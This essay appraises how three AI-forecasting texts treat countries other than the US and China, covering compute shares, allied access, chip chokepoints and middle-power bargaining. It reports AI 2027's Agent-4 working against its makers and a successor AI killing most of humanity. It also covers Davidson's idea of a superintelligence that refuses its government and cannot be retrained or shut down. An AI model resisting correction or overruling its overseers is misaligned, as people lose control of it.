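# Critiques of the US-China Two-Player View in Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and Superintelligence Strategy

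## What the three texts say about countries other than the US and China

The two-player view is the claim that only the United States and China will materially decide how the race to advanced AI ends. Critics find it in three widely read texts published between June 2024 and April 2025. The first, *Situational Awareness*, is a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out a plan for governments. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. A month later, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of the next few years.

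Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most cognitive work. The policy report *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* uses nearly the same definition, limited to economically useful work, and gives 2030 to 2040, or even earlier, as a plausible time for its arrival. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust the term AGI because a system might master calculus before it learns to drive. They would rather watch for specific dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time, and compute means the chips and data centres that train and run them. A middle power, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands or Canada, is a state with real economic or technical weight that does not lead in building frontier AI.

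Some of these countries matter because of their role in making AI chips. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. To print their fine circuits, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Steps like these are called chokepoints because one or a few suppliers control them and others cannot quickly replace those suppliers.

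### Spectators in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* has two protagonists, a fictional American company called OpenBrain and a Chinese one called DeepCent, each backed by a government. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The dates were not meant as a firm timetable. A November 2025 note explained that 2027 had been the writers' single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario follows a single storyline until October 2027, when a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, an AI that seems to be working against its makers. It then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

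In AI 2027, Russia is the first country other than the US and China to act. When Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model Agent-2 in February 2027, Russian spies try to steal it too, but fail because they started too late and had not infiltrated the right places. They routinely obtain algorithmic secrets from American companies, but Russia has no notable AGI project that could use them.

AI 2027 introduces America's allies in May 2027, describing them as "out of the loop". OpenBrain had agreed to share its models with Britain's AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests them, before deployment. But the company counts only external release as deployment and keeps its best models in-house, so Britain learns nothing about them. Britain's ignorance at this point comes from a loosely worded agreement, which a British negotiator could in principle have fixed, rather than from a shortage of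 chips or researchers.

In AI 2027, the White House understands by August how fast AI is now improving AI. To build goodwill in case of conflict, it gives its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, some useful information and limited use of a few isolated copies of Agent-3. This is a limited form of frontier access, which means permission for a country's firms and government to use the most capable AI models built elsewhere. Agent-3's successor, Agent-4, is developed within weeks. In October, after a leak to the *New York Times*, the allies discover that they have been seeing "glimpses of obsolete models".

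In *AI 2027*, other countries object to the US project but have little effect on it. European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, which *AI 2027* attributes to public pressure and the members' own fear that Agent-4 has goals its makers never intended. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 against slowing down, although the same summits have taken place. *AI 2027* does not cite foreign governments in explaining either vote.

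In the slowdown ending, diplomats consider a joint research project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in December 2027, but neither comes about. In February 2028 Russia, far behind, hints at "strategic countermeasures". Some European leaders call for a European AI effort, but European capabilities "continue to be insufficient", and the Middle East, Africa and South America recognise "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". In July 2028 the American and Chinese AIs agree on a treaty, which the two governments then approve. To carry it out, chip factories switch to making chips that can run only treaty-compliant AI. Many of those factories are presumably in Taiwan, since TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, but the scenario doesn't describe any Taiwanese official agreeing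 to the switch. Taiwan appears in the scenario as a place that China might blockade or invade. The story ends in 2030 with a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious US control".

The race ending is harsher, and other countries play an even smaller part in it. While America and China amass new weapons, "the rest of the world watches the buildup in horror". In 2029 the two leading AIs propose a common successor that is supposed to care about both nations and, *AI 2027* adds in parentheses, everyone else. Other countries then host zones for robot factories, which *AI 2027* calls "not a hard sell". In mid-2030 the successor kills almost all of humanity. Neither Washington nor Beijing wins, so the two players decide the outcome only in that their choices lead to it.

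Other countries are only partly missing from AI 2027. They spy, protest, convene and complain, and in the end they join a federation, but they don't affect the two decisions that matter, the committee's vote and the treaty. Supplier countries are more completely absent, as the main narrative doesn't mention the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea.

### Partners in a coalition under American leadership

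Aschenbrenner gives allies a better role. The chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" argues that superintelligence would give whoever holds it complete military dominance, and compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 deaths, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner attributes this to military technology about 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. If superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years, he reasons, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, and a lead of months might be enough in a very fast takeoff.

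*Situational Awareness* expects only China to keep pace with the United States, which China could outbuild in power plants and whose algorithms it could steal. But the text usually describes the American side of the race as a group, either an "alliance of democracies" or America "and her allies". Its main hope for safety is that this group gets far enough ahead, say two years, to be able to slow down at dangerous moments. It treats an early arms-control treaty with China as fanciful, because either party could gain so much by breaking it. It instead proposes a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would offer China and other adversaries noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return they would accept safety rules and limits on proliferation.

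A further chapter, "The Project", foresees a government-led American effort to build superintelligence and sets out the terms for allies. Aschenbrenner models the arrangement with the closest allies on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against third parties without each other's consent. He wants to include Britain because of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea because of their role in the chip supply chain. A wider group of countries would share in the peaceful uses of superintelligence in exchange for restraint, much as the nuclear nonproliferation system offers civilian reactors to states that forgo weapons.

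Read strictly, the Quebec model would give an ally a veto over use, which is much more than any ally gets in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. But the precedent is discouraging for junior partners, because Congress ended most atomic sharing with Britain in 1946. *Situational Awareness* also doesn't explain what an ally could do if Washington decided to go ahead without it. The United States would still lead and enforce safety rules on the rest of the world. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks the essay's forecasts against the record up to May 2026, finds that most of the technical forecasts were holding up but that no coordinated democratic coalition had formed.

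Aschenbrenner also fears that if American laboratories do not protect their model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained AI), North Korea or Iran could steal them and run superintelligence themselves.

### Rivals, suppliers and rogue states

*Superintelligence Strategy* objects to any plan in which one country tries to win outright, and cites Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as an aggressive call for one. Its alternative, the "Multipolar Strategy", starts from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it.

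Superintelligence Strategy is unclear about how many competing powers it assumes. Its central passage on deterrence says a state must expect sabotage if "*any* rival" finds its project an unacceptable risk, and that wording doesn't limit the rivals to two. Elsewhere the paper refers to "superpowers" or "major powers", and its worked example is an American project that China moves to stop. It also recommends that AI that could serve as a weapon stay with a group of "responsible states", but doesn't list the members. The paper's logic seems to allow for a third or fourth saboteur, though it never examines such a case.

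Superintelligence Strategy gives Taiwan more attention than the other two texts do, and treats it as a danger. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "critical chokepoint". They report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade at 10% or more, and argue that losing Taiwanese chips would hurt the West much more than China, which is spending heavily on its own factories. They add that an invasion might even make China the sole dominant power. They propose that nations build advanced chip plants on their own territory, with subsidies to cover the higher cost. They do not discuss what Taiwan's government might want, or might ask for in return for chips. Their section on chip manufacturing also omits the Dutch lithography machines that any new plant for the most advanced chips would need.

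Superintelligence Strategy presents smaller states mostly as proliferation risks. The "rogue actors" it aims to keep away from AI chips are terrorist groups and "small pariah states". Its example of a buyer that obtains chips under a valid licence and illegally reroutes them to China is a facility in Singapore. Allies have a role in monitoring. The paper cites the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on weapons materials, as precedents for tracking chips. It also calls for an international agreement against publishing the weights of AI models with expert-level skill in virology. In its plan, the standoff ends during a period of détente, with a slow, "multilaterally supervised" development of superintelligence and negotiated sharing of the benefits. This would give other countries a considerable role if the supervision included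 more than two countries, but the paper doesn't specify who would supervise or how they would be chosen.

### A forecast, a modelling choice and a piece of advice

Discussions of these texts often treat three claims as one, though each needs a different test. The first is a forecast that two states will decide the outcome. The second is a modelling choice to leave other states out, or in the background, to keep a scenario manageable. The third is advice that a government concerned about the outcome should deal only with Beijing or Washington.

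*AI 2027* is a forecast that also contains many modelling choices. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it says the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation", a warning it repeats for the slowdown ending. It also invites readers to write rival scenarios and offers prizes for the best. The line about insufficient European capabilities is part of the forecast. The dominance of a single American company looks more like a simplification, and the same group has since relaxed it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reruns the story with two strong American competitors only one month behind OpenBrain, but still includes only two countries. An earlier reply on the forum LessWrong, *AI 2027 Response*, had objected to the "primarily bipolar world" of the original, but it too was about missing companies rather than missing countries.

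A critic who notices that the scenario never mentions the Netherlands has found a gap in the model. To undermine the forecast, the critic must also show that including the Netherlands would change the ending.

None of the three texts advises the US and China to settle matters between themselves without other countries. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner tells Washington to assemble its allies before approaching China. In Superintelligence Strategy, Hendrycks and colleagues address "states" in general and want several kinds of international agreement. A treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute comes closer to this advice. It would halt dangerous AI development through a coalition led by the US and China, but other countries could join. Whether the advice is good is a separate question from whether the two countries will decide the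 outcome. Even if they will, a middle power may still do best by working with its neighbours, because Washington is more likely to listen to a group than to one country. A quick bargain between the US and China might still be the right first step when time is short, even if other states also influence the outcome.

### Four premises

As a forecast, the two-player view depends on four premises. If any one of them fails, some other country has a way to affect the result.

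1. The first state to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage over all the others. Aschenbrenner holds this most firmly. Hendrycks and colleagues agree that sole possession might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs, but expect sabotage to stop anyone from getting that far.
2. Only the United States and China can get there. *AI 2027* comes closest to asserting this outright, in its remarks on Russia and Europe. Aschenbrenner's version has a condition attached, namely that nobody else steals the weights.
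3. No supplier can withhold what the two need. None of the texts argues for this. It enters by silence, because the authors who discuss Taiwan worry that China might seize or cut off its factories and do not consider that a supplier might refuse to sell.
4. No other state can stop the two leaders or bind them to terms. The failed summits of October 2027 illustrate the premise without explaining it, and the words "any rival" in *Superintelligence Strategy* sit awkwardly with it.

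## Whether countries without leading AI models still count

*Questionable Narratives of Situational Awareness*, a 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls his essay nationalistic and says it "completely ignored" Europe. Aschenbrenner worries about whether companies will build their computing clusters in America or in Middle Eastern dictatorships, but they also build many in Europe. The reply adds that the European Union had just approved its AI Act, while the United States had shown little will to regulate, so it isn't obvious that American leadership is the only path to safe AGI.

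"Completely ignored" is slightly overstated, since Aschenbrenner wants Britain inside the American project. The complaint is more accurate for the European Union. But the reply doesn't explain how Europe could change the result of a race to superintelligence, and its author has little reason to address that question because he doubts that AGI is near. One commenter on the forum LessWrong also disliked Aschenbrenner's conclusions but thought the reply had objected to the essay's "vibes" without refuting its arguments.

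Other critics, from international relations, object to "AGI realism", Aschenbrenner's name for the view that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that America must lead. They argue that a drive for American dominance may isolate allies and push other states to band together against the United States. This is mainly an objection to Aschenbrenner's advice, though it also implies that other states would react.

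A review in the magazine Inference makes the most direct complaint about *AI 2027*. It says the scenario treats every country except the US and China as "background extras", and calls this a "Bay Area bubble view". The reviewer expects AI companies to keep releasing their best models because they need the revenue to pay for research, so foreign governments would have a fair idea of how far AI had come. That may well be right, but knowing about AI progress doesn't necessarily give a government the power to affect it. The European leaders in the scenario know about the race by October 2027 and still can't stop it.

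The forecast would be more doubtful if a third country could build frontier AI itself, or if building it first gave a smaller advantage than the three texts assume.

### Who has the compute

Defenders of the two-player view can point to the distribution of compute. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the AI world as "currently bipolar". In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of how well large groups of AI chips work together. China had 15%, and all other countries had the remaining 10%. The United States also released forty notable AI models in 2024, compared with fifteen from China and three from Europe.

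*AI 2027* seems at first to leave other countries more compute. In its scenario, American companies have 70% of the world's compute in August 2027 and China has 10%. The remaining 20% is twice China's share and equal to OpenBrain's. This raises the question of why China is a contender with 10% while nobody else is a contender with 20%.

One reason is that this fifth is much larger than the share projected in *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement on which the scenario draws. *Compute Forecast* projects who will own the world's AI chips and who will use them. Owners outside the United States and China had 9% at the end of 2024 and fall to 5% by the end of 2027. Users there fall from 18% to 11% over the same period, as the leading American companies crowd them out. The scenario's round numbers therefore leave other countries nearly twice the 11%.

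Dean assigns Chinese users about half of the compute owned outside the US and China in 2024, because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies can rent it or smuggle the chips into China.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future, covers 2026 and later. It estimates Europe's current share at about 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025, and projects that it will rise briefly to 8% in 2028 before falling back to just over 5% in 2031.

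| Estimate | What it counts | US | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segal, May 2025 | GPU cluster performance | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| *AI 2027*, August 2027 | compute of US companies and of China | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Dean, end of 2027 | chips by owner | 87% | 8% (four largest firms) | 5% |
| Dean, end of 2027 | chips by user | about 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Europe 2031, 2031 | electrical capacity | just under 70% | 15% | about 16% |

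These figures are not fully comparable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* counts chips by owner, wherever the chips are located, and finds that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 bases its European figure on a list of data centres in Europe. A Microsoft data centre in France would therefore count as American in the first estimate and European in the second.

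The choice of unit also affects each country's share, especially China's. Europe 2031 counts gigawatts of electrical capacity, which gives China about 11% of the world total today. China's share is only about 5% if processing power is counted instead, in H100-equivalents (the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip). The share is lower because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

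That 5% is a problem for the two-player view. Europe's data centres use the same efficient hardware as America's, so Europe hosts roughly as much processing power as China owns. China can add to its total by renting abroad, and American companies own some of the processing power in Europe. Even so, the amount of processing power can't fully explain why China counts as a player and Europe doesn't.

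Concentration explains more of the difference. In *AI 2027*, China's "only advantage is centralization", since DeepCent uses almost all of the country's compute and more than half is at one site. The compute outside the two leading countries belongs to many owners under many governments. Outside Europe, the largest national totals on Europe 2031's list of announced giant projects are 5 gigawatts each, in the United Arab Emirates and India. France should have nearly 8 gigawatts by 2031. Of the roughly 370 gigawatts forecast worldwide, France would have about 2% and the other two a little over 1% each. Combining such shares wouldn't produce a competitor, because a large training run needs chips with fast links between them. Dean doubts that even OpenAI could spread one over its suppliers' separate data centres in 2024.

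American compute is also scattered, though. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Google alone has about 5 million, or roughly 25% of the world total. That puts the total near 20 million and the three companies' combined share below a fifth. Competing at the frontier has therefore taken far less compute than a superpower's national total. The claim that only the United States and China can reach superintelligence describes who is trying better than it describes who could try if several rich countries pooled their chips behind one laboratory.

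### What being first is worth

Countries may also matter without building frontier AI. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, Leicht accepts that policy made where AI is developed has outsized influence worldwide, but he argues that the consequences for people's lives depend heavily on the many economies that will only use it. Middle powers can also affect the leaders' plans, because a strategy that pushes partners to side with the rival, or leaves them unwilling to adopt the leader's rules, may undermine its own goals.

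Leicht argues that these countries' room to act depends on what the leaders are trying to win. If Washington and Beijing treat AI as a weapon and restrict access to it, a middle power needs a patron, and must make itself both hard to replace and safe to trust with secrets. If they sell AI as others sell oil, a middle power mostly needs something to offer in return, such as useful data or a place in the supply chain. The hardest case is a mixed one, in which America restricts its models while China offers slightly worse ones cheaply. A country that took the Chinese offer might later find that it needed the capabilities it had given up. Leicht concedes that access in each case depends on the great powers' trade and foreign policies.

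If Aschenbrenner is right about how much military power a short lead would bring, the winner could overrule other countries' choices about using AI. That would require a small research lead to grow into a large one, and the large lead to translate into power over other states.

The Inference reviewer of *AI 2027* doubts both steps. Laboratories are short of compute for experiments, so vast numbers of automated programmers would make research only 1.2 to 3 times as fast, while the reviewer takes the scenario to assume 5 times. New AI weapons would also enter a world that already has nuclear deterrence. The critics from international relations add the example of Afghanistan, which the United States left in 2021 despite overwhelming technological superiority. States fight most wars for limited aims and accept only limited losses, so the better-armed side often stops short of victory.

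The Afghan example is weaker than it looks. A superior power may decide a war isn't worth the sacrifice, but superintelligence might reduce that sacrifice, and the US would care far more about a rival's superintelligence than it did about Afghanistan. The doubts about research speed are more serious, because without rapid growth a lead of months doesn't widen. Even then, Leicht's argument doesn't quite refute the two-player view, because that view is about how the race ends, while his main point is that much of what people care about will depend on other decisions.

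### Allies as part of the American side

A defender of the two-player view can also count the allies as part of one of the players. In this two-bloc reading, China competes with a US-led group of democracies that includes the Netherlands and Japan. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a recent example of this reading, describes one future in which "America and our allies" lead China by 12 to 24 months and another in which China is nearly level. Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese developers.

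Anthropic attributes the democracies' lead in compute partly to allied companies such as TSMC, Samsung and ASML. But in its favourable scenario, every leading laboratory is in the United States, and American AI is the backbone of the world economy. It mainly recommends that the US government tighten chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models and promote American AI abroad. It treats the allies as suppliers and customers, and as supporters of rules that the United States would take the lead in writing.

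In Anthropic's own argument, other countries also matter as buyers. Anthropic warns that China could make up for weaker models if it adopted AI faster at home and sold cheap AI around the world. In the unfavourable scenario, Chinese data centres spread through poorer countries and give Beijing influence there. If so, governments and companies that build no frontier AI help decide which bloc comes out ahead.

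The main objection to the two-bloc reading is that allies have interests of their own. An ally may share Washington's fear of Beijing but still want guaranteed access to the best models and some of the profits, while Washington may prefer to keep the models in the United States.

A month after Anthropic published its scenarios, a dispute over its own models tested this. In April 2026, the company had given a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both off for all customers to be sure of complying. It called the order disproportionate,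 according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

The order made no exception for allies such as Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy, according to *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026). Some early users, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the older preview, but *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency lost its access. Washington eased the ban in late June, starting with "trusted" American firms, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). By 1 July the White House had cleared both models after a cybersecurity review, and access returned (*White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*,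 Ticong, 2026).

This is good evidence against treating the allies as part of the American player. A single letter cut off governments that share intelligence with Washington. *AI 2027* overestimated what allies would get, since in its scenario the White House gives the Five Eyes countries at least a few isolated copies. It is weaker evidence that allies have no influence, because the ban lasted less than three weeks and American customers lost the newer models too. Some allies also reacted as Leicht predicts. The News International reported that French and German intelligence agencies were now working with European companies, and a longer ban would presumably have caused more than this small shift.

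### A frontier model of their own

The most ambitious response would be for the allies to build a frontier model together. Leicht wrote in 2025 that middle powers control neither the compute nor the models they depend on. By June 2026 he had estimated that changing this would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus roughly $100 billion for every six months of delay. His ideal group is the European Union, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea. He thinks Britain, Japan and South Korea might prefer their own deals with Washington, which would leave Canada and part of Europe to start the project.

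The sum, $125 billion a year, is large but not absurd for such a group. Dean projects that the leading company will spend $100 billion on compute in 2027. Leicht thinks the project would need about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By Dean's figures, each is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so the project would have about 7.5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had at the end of 2025. But Dean expects the leading company to have 15 to 20 million by the end of 2027. On these numbers, the allies could have a formidable amount of compute by recent standards, but at most half as much as the leader.

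Dependence on the United States would be a harder problem than money. The project would have to buy American chips and, at the start, use American coding agents, and Washington could refuse both. It could also retaliate with tariffs or withhold intelligence. The allies' best response would be to threaten to cut off chipmaking equipment and memory. Leicht doubts that any treasury would pay for a project so exposed to pressure, with no clear way to earn the money back, and he thinks it probably won't happen. He would rather see middle powers build data centres for American AI companies in exchange for the same access as American customers. The companies would then have a reason to lobby against the next ban.

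Segal raises the possibility that middle powers will never catch up, because the gap will widen if frontier AI keeps requiring huge amounts of capital and energy and if the best models can help build better ones. In December 2025, *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* put European AI companies 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. That lag would matter little if progress were steady, but in *AI 2027* most of the story takes place in the last six months.

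So the case for a joint model depends on how much time there is. *Europe 2031* also describes a more ambitious policy that would triple Europe's share of world compute to 15%, with most of the gain coming from America's share. Because large data centres take years to build, most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 or 2031. If superintelligence comes on the schedule of *AI 2027*, that is too late to produce a third competitor. If AGI arrives in the 2030s, the allies still have time to build one, provided they start soon and can get the chips.

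## Whether chip suppliers can influence the race

Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines may be able to influence the race without a frontier model of their own, by refusing to supply the United States or China until they get what they want. The two-player view assumes that no supplier can do this.

A chokepoint gives its holder leverage if the buyer can't replace the supply before the race is over and the holder can withstand both the economic losses from withholding it and the buyer's retaliation. ASML and TSMC both look irreplaceable for now, but it is much less clear that the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could withstand the losses or the retaliation.

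### ASML and the Netherlands

A Dutch embargo on ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines would work slowly, because chip factories would keep using the machines they already have. The world's stock of AI chips would still grow, but less quickly than planned. On the timetable of *AI 2027*, the embargo would take effect too late to change much, but it could greatly affect how much compute each side had in a race that lasted into the 2030s. The Dutch could act faster by refusing to maintain machines already in use. But the machines that print American AI chips are mostly in Taiwan, so the Dutch would have to cut off TSMC to put pressure on Washington.

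The dispute over the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, gives some idea of what export controls could cost chip suppliers and how the US could pressure them to comply. ASML can sell China only some of its immersion deep ultraviolet machines, an older type of lithography equipment. The bill would ban those exports entirely and further limit servicing in China, according to van Gerven (2026), in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*. Up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) reports that allies would have 150 days to align their export controls. Foreign companies that didn't comply could lose American components, software or customers, as Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for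 Pax Silica alliance* explains.

The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned against "cooperation by force" on a visit to Washington in June 2026. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reports that by November the Dutch government was calling the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners. As a vote in Congress approached, the Dutch parliament then wrote to American lawmakers, arguing that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

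Taken literally, the premise that no supplier can withhold what the two countries need is false. China already can't buy all the Dutch machines it wants, and Congress would have little reason to fight over the rest if they made no difference. But if Washington can dictate what ASML sells, the United States holds most of that influence. The Dutch have reportedly responded only with protests and letters. Perhaps the Dutch government values the alliance too much to threaten American customers, or expects that it would lose more than it gained.

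### TSMC and Taiwan

TSMC could exert pressure much faster because it makes the chips themselves. If it stopped deliveries, American companies would run short of new chips within months, and replacement factories take years to build.

Taiwan would find it very hard to use this power. Its economy depends heavily on chip exports, and its defence on American weapons and support. It also can't credibly threaten to supply China instead, since China is the country that might invade. According to Focus Taiwan, Taiwan signed a joint statement with the United States in January 2026 endorsing the principles of Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains. Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs presented the statement as a sign of the island's importance in the AI supply chain.

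In *AI 2027*, TSMC makes over 80% of American AI chips, but Taiwan's government plays no part. This omission matters less than it might seem, because Taiwan would probably go along if Washington and Beijing agreed that chip factories should make only treaty-compliant chips. Taiwan might ask for a security guarantee first, though, which could delay or change a treaty.

Several suppliers acting together would be in a better position than either country alone. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht paired the threat to withhold equipment and memory with an offer that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would supply only the United States if they could buy some of the finished chips. If Washington refused, they could even threaten to sell to China. Leicht thinks the United States would still be in the stronger position, because it could cut off an ally with much less harm to itself.

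Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers against threatening to cut off supplies, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It would rather have both sides show restraint because each depends on the other. But dependence restrains Washington only if Washington believes the supplies could stop, so this gentler approach still relies on an implied threat.

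### Chips in exchange for access

The most detailed plan for using these chokepoints is Tom Davidson's *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced during the intelligence explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought in 2026. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Davidson expects American companies to build superintelligence, which might leave the United States producing 99% of world GDP. Until then, middle powers have leverage because the United States needs them to beat China. Suppliers therefore matter most when the two leaders are close. If the United States gained the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for, it would have less reason to worry about allies changing sides.

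Davidson wants middle powers to use this leverage to secure access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, with comparable access for their armed forces. That might be enough to keep them economically relevant, because AI creates value in combination with factories, workers, expertise and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. The argument works only if AI companies capture no more than a modest part of the gains, which Davidson hopes will be the case.

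To discourage a cut-off, middle powers could host data centres, adopt AI widely, buy shares in AI companies and support American foreign policy. Davidson doesn't recommend that they build frontier models, because catching up looks too hard.

They would also need an alternative if Washington refused, and China is the only other source of frontier AI. If China offered access and the United States didn't, Davidson thinks they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He concedes that this is far from politically acceptable today. One commenter worried that encouraging middle powers to play both sides would lead to chaos.

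Selling to China would make an embargo on the United States more affordable for the Netherlands, which would gain a large customer. It wouldn't help Taiwan. Congress also strongly objects even to sales of older machines, as the MATCH Act shows. A country that carried out the threat would supply China with some of the equipment it most lacks. That could change which of the two leaders wins, a possibility the two-player view rules out.

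Even if allies struck a successful bargain, the United States could break it once it had superintelligence and no longer needed their chips. Davidson suggests that allies eventually demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centres if Washington withdrew access. He credits the idea to the AI Futures Project and expects it to become realistic only after the world understands what AGI means for security. He also wants middle powers with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to retaliate after a first strike, for bargaining power.

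If middle powers fall far behind anyway, Davidson thinks they should first demand a pause in AI development, though he expects that Washington may refuse. His backup is a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States crush them. The United States could still become as rich as it liked, but its AI would never attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. In the optimistic case, Washington would give up little, because it doesn't want to conquer its allies and would gain their cooperation.

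Davidson himself objects that the promise in this backup would be binding only if the United States couldn't break it by retraining the AI, turning it off, building a stronger one or sending the army to destroy its data centres. That would mean permanently handing political and military power to AI, which Davidson says might "seem insane to the US". Verification would also be very difficult, because inspectors would have to judge who would win a conflict between the AI and everyone trying to overrule it, and they can't learn that by checking how developers trained it. A commenter added that the handover would have to come early enough to reassure the middle powers but late enough not to be reckless, and doubted that both were possible.

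Davidson thinks control would more likely pass to such an AI gradually. Because allied leverage shrinks as the United States pulls ahead, he wants middle powers to start now with smaller demands. These include transparency about how the US government's AI models are meant to behave, and military AI designed to obey international law. These demands seem the most realistic parts of the plan, but meeting them wouldn't prevent a determined government from changing its models later.

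Davidson, who lives in Britain and admits to bias, isn't certain that stronger middle powers would be good for the world. They would guard against the failure of American democracy and could press the US and China to slow down. But more independent powers could also mean more wars, fiercer competition and weaker control over bioweapons, and alerting governments to superintelligence might make it arrive sooner.

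### Factories as the next bottleneck

Chips may not remain the scarcest input. Leicht points out that curing diseases, as AI companies promise to do, requires testing drugs and building plants to make them. His main example is a robot factory connected to a frontier model. The model proposes a better way to make a component, the factory tries it, and sensors send the results back so the model can improve the design. Leicht thinks a factory that can do this may be almost as hard to build as the AI. European, Japanese and South Korean manufacturers could therefore own something that American AI companies need.

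Leicht warns these countries not to sell such factories before they understand what the factories are worth. An investor who expects rapid progress in AI might offer a few billion dollars for a firm that its owners value at a few hundred million. The owners would profit, but their country might lose its stake in the AI economy for decades. Leicht wants governments to screen foreign purchases, and manufacturers to install sensors, retrain workers and make production lines easy to change. Otherwise, American companies may find it easier to rebuild the factories at home. Even if these measures succeed, the United States would still have more leverage than its allies and an incentive to re-industrialise and cut them out.

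Factories are also easier to replace than ASML's machines, because many countries have them. Brookings reports that China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan. Middle powers therefore have little leverage over China in manufacturing. Their leverage over the United States depends on how reluctant it is to rely on Chinese factories and how long it would take to build its own.

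### When leverage becomes a liability

*Europe 2031*, a June 2026 scenario by a group of European AI researchers, shows how a chokepoint could endanger the country that holds it. In 2028, Washington presses the Netherlands to stop selling older lithography machines to China. Other EU members offer little support, and the Dutch give in without getting anything in return. A year later, the United States rations frontier AI by country, and American cloud companies halve the compute they allocate to most of Europe. Too few EU governments vote to retaliate. In 2030, the leading American AI company buys struggling European carmakers and turns their plants into robot factories, much as Leicht fears.

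*Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* (Schaefer, 2026) retells a scenario in which ASML is Europe's only remaining leverage by 2031. The White House decides to take control of the company because it sees Europe drifting towards China. The American vice president calls the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany and threatens to cut off computing power unless they agree. ASML's machines are still irreplaceable, but Europe can't withstand retaliation because it depends on American compute. This is also a problem for Davidson's plan, because middle powers would have to be close enough to China to make their threat believable without alarming Washington so much that it acted first.

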